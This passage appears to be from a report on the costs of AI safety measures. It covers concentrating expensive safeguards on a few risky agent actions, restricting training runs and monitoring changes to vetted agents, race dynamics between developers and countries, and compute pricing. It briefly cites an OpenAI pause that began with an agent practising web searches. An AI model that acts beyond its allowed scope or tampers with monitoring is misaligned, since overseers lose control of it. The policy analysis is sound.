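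Developers could also use their most expensive safeguards selectively. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (2026), Gooen points out that making 0.1% of an AI system's actions 100 times as expensive raises the total cost by only about 10%:

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099

The extra money could pay for closer checks while the system works, or for a more transparent or more thoroughly tested model. Gooen suggests that certain decisions in AI development might be reserved for a few vetted agents, perhaps with government approval.

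This works only if the developer can tell which actions are risky. If 1% of actions need the costly treatment, the total cost almost doubles. False alarms can have the same effect. Suppose one action in 1,000 is risky, and a detector catches every risky action but also flags one harmless action in 100. About 1.1% of all actions then get the treatment, and the total cost more than doubles. An inexpensive second check could remove many of the false alarms, much as Anthropic's two-stage classifiers do.

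Gooen also suggests designing the work so that few actions are risky. Companies already do this with money by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and making everyone else send them requests. A developer could similarly let ordinary agents write code and propose experiments, but allow only a vetted agent to start a training run or change a monitoring system.

Gooen accepts that the idea would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks. OpenAI's September pause is a reason to worry that it is, since the pause began with an agent practising web searches, which doesn't seem like a critical task. Restricting internet access for every agent might have prevented the problem, but a safeguard applied that broadly has to add little overhead.

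The average cost can also understate the effect on repeated improvement. Gooen lists developing frontier language models among the tasks that are most important to get right. If a developer applied the hundredfold cost to all of its AI research and nothing else, its average cost across all customers could still be low. But almost all of the added cost would fall on research, which determines how fast the next model arrives. To avoid this, the developer would have to identify the risky actions within research, too, and apply the cost only to those.

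### Racing and common rules

Safety measures put a developer behind its rivals only if the rivals do not take similar measures. In the growth model, two equal developers that both spend 10% on safety stay level, and both reach takeoff about 11 months later than they otherwise would. Leike thought companies in a highly competitive market could not sustain large alignment taxes without enforced common standards. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary industry-wide slowdown (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

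In an essay on restraining AI capabilities, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues that the common comparison of the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither race. In Carlsmith's example, a country thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

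Whether the country should race depends on how much it values winning. Suppose it values a world under its own leadership at 1, a shared order at 0.7, a world under its rival's leadership at 0.4 and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. These are the first country's expected values:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes slowly | 0.63 | 0.16 |
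| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival goes slowly or rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If the rival has similar preferences, both can keep going slowly as long as each trusts the other to do the same, even if there is no penalty for breaking the agreement. But if the country values a shared order at only 0.5 and its rival's leadership at 0, going slowly together is worth 0.45, less than the 0.50 from rushing alone, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

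Wrong beliefs can also undermine cooperation. As Carlsmith notes, a country that doesn't believe in the risk may rush regardless of what others do. A country may also start the race it feared if it simply assumes its rival will rush.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about regulation within a country than between countries, because a government can hold all companies within its borders to the same standard. No equivalent authority exists internationally, and he worries that creating one could concentrate too much power. Strict rules in only some countries could also give authoritarian governments an advantage.

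A developer that is ahead can still slow down on its own, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. The size of the lead limits how long it can do this. A developer without a lead can drop out of the race and publish safety research for others to use, but those that stay in will continue to create risk.

Common rules must also account for where work moves when a model is restricted. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model, most of the computing power moved to other models. A rule that covers only the most capable systems might similarly shift work to the next most capable ones. OpenAI suggests that discussions about the pace of AI should consider how best to use the computing power that new controls free up. Some of it could go to safety research.

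### Cheaper computing power

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, summarises a model of how the price of computing affects safety in a race between AI developers. In the model, each developer divides its spending between performance, which helps it compete, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. Safety can become more expensive as performance rises.

When computing gets cheaper, developers can afford more performance and more safety work. Suppose a price cut lets each developer double both, and the safety work needed for the same protection grows as performance^θ. If θ is 0.5, doubling performance requires only 1.41 times as much safety work, so the developers become safer. If θ is 1.5, it requires 2.83 times as much, so they become less safe even though they do twice as much safety work.

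When developers are identical, cheaper computing therefore improves safety only if safety work keeps up with performance. If safety work can't keep up, making computing more expensive would improve safety, which is one argument for slowing AI development.

Competition changes how much each developer is willing to do for safety. In the model, safety is highest when one developer has an overwhelming advantage, and lower when rivals are evenly matched. It can be lowest when one developer has a small lead, because those behind may cut safety to catch up. So if the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take more care, greater risks taken by its rivals could offset the benefit.

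Subsidies can backfire for the same reason. Helping a developer that is behind brings it into closer competition with the leader, so helping the leader is generally safer, though this depends on some of the model's assumptions. Even subsidizing the more careful developer can push its rival to take more risks. That subsidy is usually still a good idea if the rival sees almost no danger, because the rival would take those risks anyway, but it is unclear whether it helps when the two developers' beliefs about the danger are closer.

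Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager conclude that changing only the price of computing is not an especially promising way to improve safety. They expect better results from conditional subsidies, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit. A large enough discount would cover what a developer spent on passing, so being careful would no longer put it at a disadvantage to rivals.
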